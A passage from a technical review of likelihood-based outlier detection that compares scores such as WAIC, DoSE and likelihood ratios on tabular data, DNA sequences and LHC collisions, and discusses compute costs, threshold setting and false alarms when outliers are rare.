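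The flow had the highest mean AUROC, 0.858, and the runner-up had 0.836. The flow's AUROC was below 0.6 on five tables and below 0.5 only on a table of yeast measurements, where it was 0.465. All these averages are somewhat optimistic because the group chose each detector's settings by its mean AUROC on the same 47 tables.

A low AUROC can also mean that the outliers are hard for any method to detect. Kim and colleagues therefore judge the likelihood against its competitors, and count a dataset as a failure only if it meets two conditions:

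1. More than a share β of the other detectors have a higher AUROC than the likelihood.
2. Even the smallest lead among those detectors is larger than a margin γ.

With CIFAR-10 as the training data and SVHN as the outliers, both conditions are met, because the likelihood of a Glow reaches only 0.064 and other methods exceed 0.9. None of the 47 tables meets both conditions for any β from 8/13 to 12/13 and any γ from 0.3 to 0.6.

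This result is weak evidence because the second condition is so strict. If one detector beats the likelihood by only a tiny margin, the dataset no longer counts as a failure, however far ahead the others are. On the yeast table, seven detectors beat the likelihood, one of them by only 0.0002. It is more convincing that no detector beat the likelihood by more than 0.166 on any table. That largest lead was also on the yeast table, where eight of the 13 competitors scored below 0.5.

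Kim and colleagues offer two reasons for the difference from images, one of which is that tables have fewer dimensions. Most ADBench tables have under 100 features, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. Outliers with lower entropy than the normal data get higher likelihoods, and with independent features this advantage adds up across features. Suppose a model has correctly learned that every feature of the normal data follows a standard Gaussian, and the outliers differ only in having a standard deviation of 0.95. The AUROC of the likelihood is about 0.44 with 10 features, 0.30 with 100 and 0.002 with 3,072.

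To test whether high dimension causes the failures on images, they compressed the images into fewer, roughly independent components. Cutting 1,024 components to 30 raised the AUROC on CIFAR-100 → SVHN from 0.084 to 0.349 and lowered it on SVHN → CIFAR-100 from 0.993 to 0.862. Even with 30 components, the AUROC stayed below 0.5 on all three pairs with SVHN as the outliers. High dimension doesn't always cause a failure either, since the flow scored 0.875 on the widest ADBench table, which has 1,555 features.

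The other reason is that columns in a table predict each other less well than neighbouring pixels do. The group measured this by estimating the number of independent directions in which the data varies and dividing it by the number of features. The ratio is 0.4% for CIFAR-10, 42% for a table of satellite measurements and 81% for a table of waveforms. Of the 28 tables on which the flow did not rank first or second, 82% had a ratio below 50%, but that figure means little without the same share for the other 19 tables.

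A more elaborate score has little room to improve on these results. On the same 47 tables, the typicality test had a mean AUROC of 0.818, below the plain likelihood's 0.858. The outliers mostly have low likelihood, so a test that also flags unusually high likelihood mainly adds false alarms. The typicality test did help on the yeast table. DoSE also treats unusually high likelihood as suspicious, so it probably raises some of the same false alarms, but the comparison did not include DoSE or WAIC. On the card transactions that Choi and colleagues used, which ADBench also contains, the flow reached 0.956 and a linear method from 2003 reached 0.954.

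Tables with thousands of strongly correlated columns may behave more like images. Kim and colleagues name gene data as an example and warn that their findings may not extend to it.

### DNA sequences and particle collisions

On DNA, WAIC did not improve on the plain likelihood, although there was room for improvement. Ren and colleagues trained a recurrent network on 250-letter fragments from ten classes of bacteria and used fragments from 60 classes discovered later as outliers.

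| Score | AUROC | False alarm rate when catching 80% of outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain likelihood | 0.626 | 66.1% |
| WAIC, five models | 0.628 | 65.7% |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.755 | 47.4% |

The ratio corrects for the share of G and C letters, which an ensemble can't do if all five models learn the same bias. Even with the ratio, the AUROC tended to be higher for unknown classes of bacteria that were genetically further from the nearest known class (correlation 0.57).

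In particle physics, combining several scores gave a clearer gain. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) look for rare collisions that known physics does not predict. *Rare and Different* (Caron, Hendriks and Verheyen, 2021) trained a flow and 63 small networks on simulated ordinary collisions. Each small network learned to give the same fixed output for every ordinary collision, so a different output suggests an unusual one. These networks are not generative models, so the method only resembles WAIC and DoSE.

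They converted the scores to a common scale from 0 to 1 and combined them in four ways, including the average and the maximum. The flow's score and the networks' combined score had a correlation of only 0.12, so the two scores contained largely different information.

On an open test set, the flow alone had the best median result across the simulated signals. On a secret test set, whose signals the developers did not know, the combined scores beat the flow on the minimum, median and maximum results. The secret test is better evidence because nobody could tune a method to it. Caron and colleagues suggest that the flow overestimates the likelihood of extreme collisions because it has few training examples of them.

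### What the scores cost

Bomatter and colleagues report that training one of their flow-matching models took about 20 hours on an L40S, a data-centre graphics card, and that computing 1,000 likelihoods took about 6 minutes. The table scales these times to the other scores.

| Score | Preparation | Work for each new image |
|---|---|---|
| Raw likelihood | One model, 20 hours | One likelihood, 0.36 seconds |
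| DoSE | One model, plus 1 hour to compute statistics for 10,000 training images | One likelihood, 0.36 seconds |
| Likelihood ratio | Two models, 40 hours, plus 20 hours for each further mutation rate tried | Two likelihoods, 0.72 seconds |
| WAIC | Five models, 100 hours | Five likelihoods, 1.8 seconds |

DoSE adds almost no compute beyond running the model, because its statistics come from the same calculation as the likelihood. For WAIC, the group needed four extra models for each of three datasets, which took about 400 hours on top of the roughly 100 hours for the main comparison. The group's own noise test takes less compute than the raw likelihood, because it needs only the latent code and skips the volume term.

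The score test needs only one trained model, but it must compute the gradient of the log-likelihood for every new input. This usually takes a few times as long as computing the log-likelihood itself. Training software normally sums gradients over a batch, but the score test needs a separate gradient for each image, so it loses some of the speed of batch processing. Storing one scaling factor for each of the 44 million parameters of the Glow in Dauncey and colleagues' tests takes about 176 megabytes, which is manageable. The gradient is harder to compute for flow-matching and diffusion models, where a single likelihood takes many passes through the network. Likelihood regret is also slow because it runs an optimiser on each input.

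The extra computation matters much less for small tables. The card-fraud VAEs had hidden layers of 32 and 30 units, so training five of them takes little compute.

Even one likelihood can take too long to compute. The LHC's hardware triggers are electronic circuits that decide within a tiny fraction of a second which collisions to keep. In *Distilling Normalizing Flows for Real-Time Anomaly Detection at the LHC*, Tahseen, Clarke Hall and colleagues (2026) note that limits on time and hardware have kept flow likelihoods out of these triggers. They train a large flow offline, then train a small network or a set of decision trees to reproduce its likelihood. The same method could in principle reproduce a WAIC or DoSE score, which would remove the extra computation per input, but the ensemble would still have to be trained.

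### Setting a threshold without outliers

A user can set the threshold of any score as in DoSE, from the scores of held-out genuine inputs. Suppose the detector flags every new input that looks more suspicious than the k-th most suspicious of n held-out ones. A new genuine input is equally likely to land in any of the n + 1 possible positions in the ranking, so

probability of a false alarm = k / (n + 1)

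With 999 held-out inputs and k = 10, this rate is 1% on average over possible held-out sets. The rate for any one set varies around that average with a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points, or about 0.14 points with 5,000 held-out inputs.

The formula holds even for a useless score, so getting the planned false alarm rate isn't evidence that the detector works.

Setting a threshold for a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 held-out inputs. With exactly that many, the threshold depends on the input with the most anomalous score.

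The method also assumes that the held-out inputs are all genuine, which is hard to ensure when nobody has labelled them. Suppose 2% of them are undetected outliers with the highest scores. A threshold meant to flag 1% then falls in the middle of those outliers, and the detector misses about half of similar outliers in future. Outliers in the training data also make detection worse. When Kim and colleagues raised the number of training outliers from 1% to 5% of the number of normal rows on three tables, the flow's AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.04.

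Genuine inputs can also change over time. If customers start spending differently in December, a threshold set on October data will produce more false alarms than planned.

### When outliers are rare

A low false alarm rate can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 1 input in 1,000 is an outlier, and that a detector catches 80% of outliers with a false alarm rate of 5%. Among 100,000 inputs there are 100 outliers, of which it flags 80. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 genuine inputs, or 4,995. Only 80 of the 5,075 alarms are real, about 1.6%. In general, if π is the share of outliers, D the detection rate and F the false alarm rate,

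share of alarms that are real = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

Catching every outlier would raise the share only to 2.0%, so the false alarm rate matters most here. A stricter threshold lowers that rate but also catches fewer outliers. If the scores of both groups follow Gaussians with the same spread, the detector in the example has an AUROC of about 0.96, which is higher than most results on the harder image pairs. The table shows the effect of making its threshold stricter.

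| False alarm rate | Outliers caught, out of 100 | False alarms, out of 99,900 | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 56 | 999 | 5.3% |
| 0.1% | 27 | 100 | 21% |
| 0.01% | 11 | 10 | 52% |

When half of the alarms are real, the detector misses 89 of the 100 outliers. Whether the first row is acceptable depends on how the effort of checking an alarm compares with the harm of missing an outlier.

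The card-fraud test used equal numbers of frauds and normal transactions, which hides this problem. In the full dataset, only about 0.17% of transactions are frauds. At that rate, with thresholds that catch 95% of frauds, about 1.0% of the single VAE's alarms would be actual frauds, compared with 1.1% for WAIC and 3.9% for the classifier.

False alarms are less of a problem where outliers are common. Ren and colleagues cite estimates that 60% to 80% of DNA sequences belong to unknown bacteria. If 70% do, about 80% of the likelihood ratio's alarms would be correct, even with its false alarm rate of 47.4%. This is a modest gain over flagging every sequence, which would be correct 70% of the time.

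Physicists can work with unreliable alarms because they only need to know whether a detector flags more collisions than known physics predicts, not which collisions are unusual. Caron and colleagues therefore measure a detector by dividing the share of collisions from new physics that it flags by the square root of its false alarm rate, which is the share of ordinary collisions it flags. They use false alarm rates from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000.

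Suppose a sample contains a million ordinary collisions and 1,000 new ones. The number of ordinary collisions varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 1,000, so an excess of 1,000 can't be distinguished from chance variation. A threshold that keeps 20% of the new collisions and 1 in 10,000 of the ordinary ones leaves 200 new and about 100 ordinary. The standard deviation is then about 10, so the excess is 20 standard deviations. This works only if the physicists can accurately predict how many ordinary collisions will pass the threshold.
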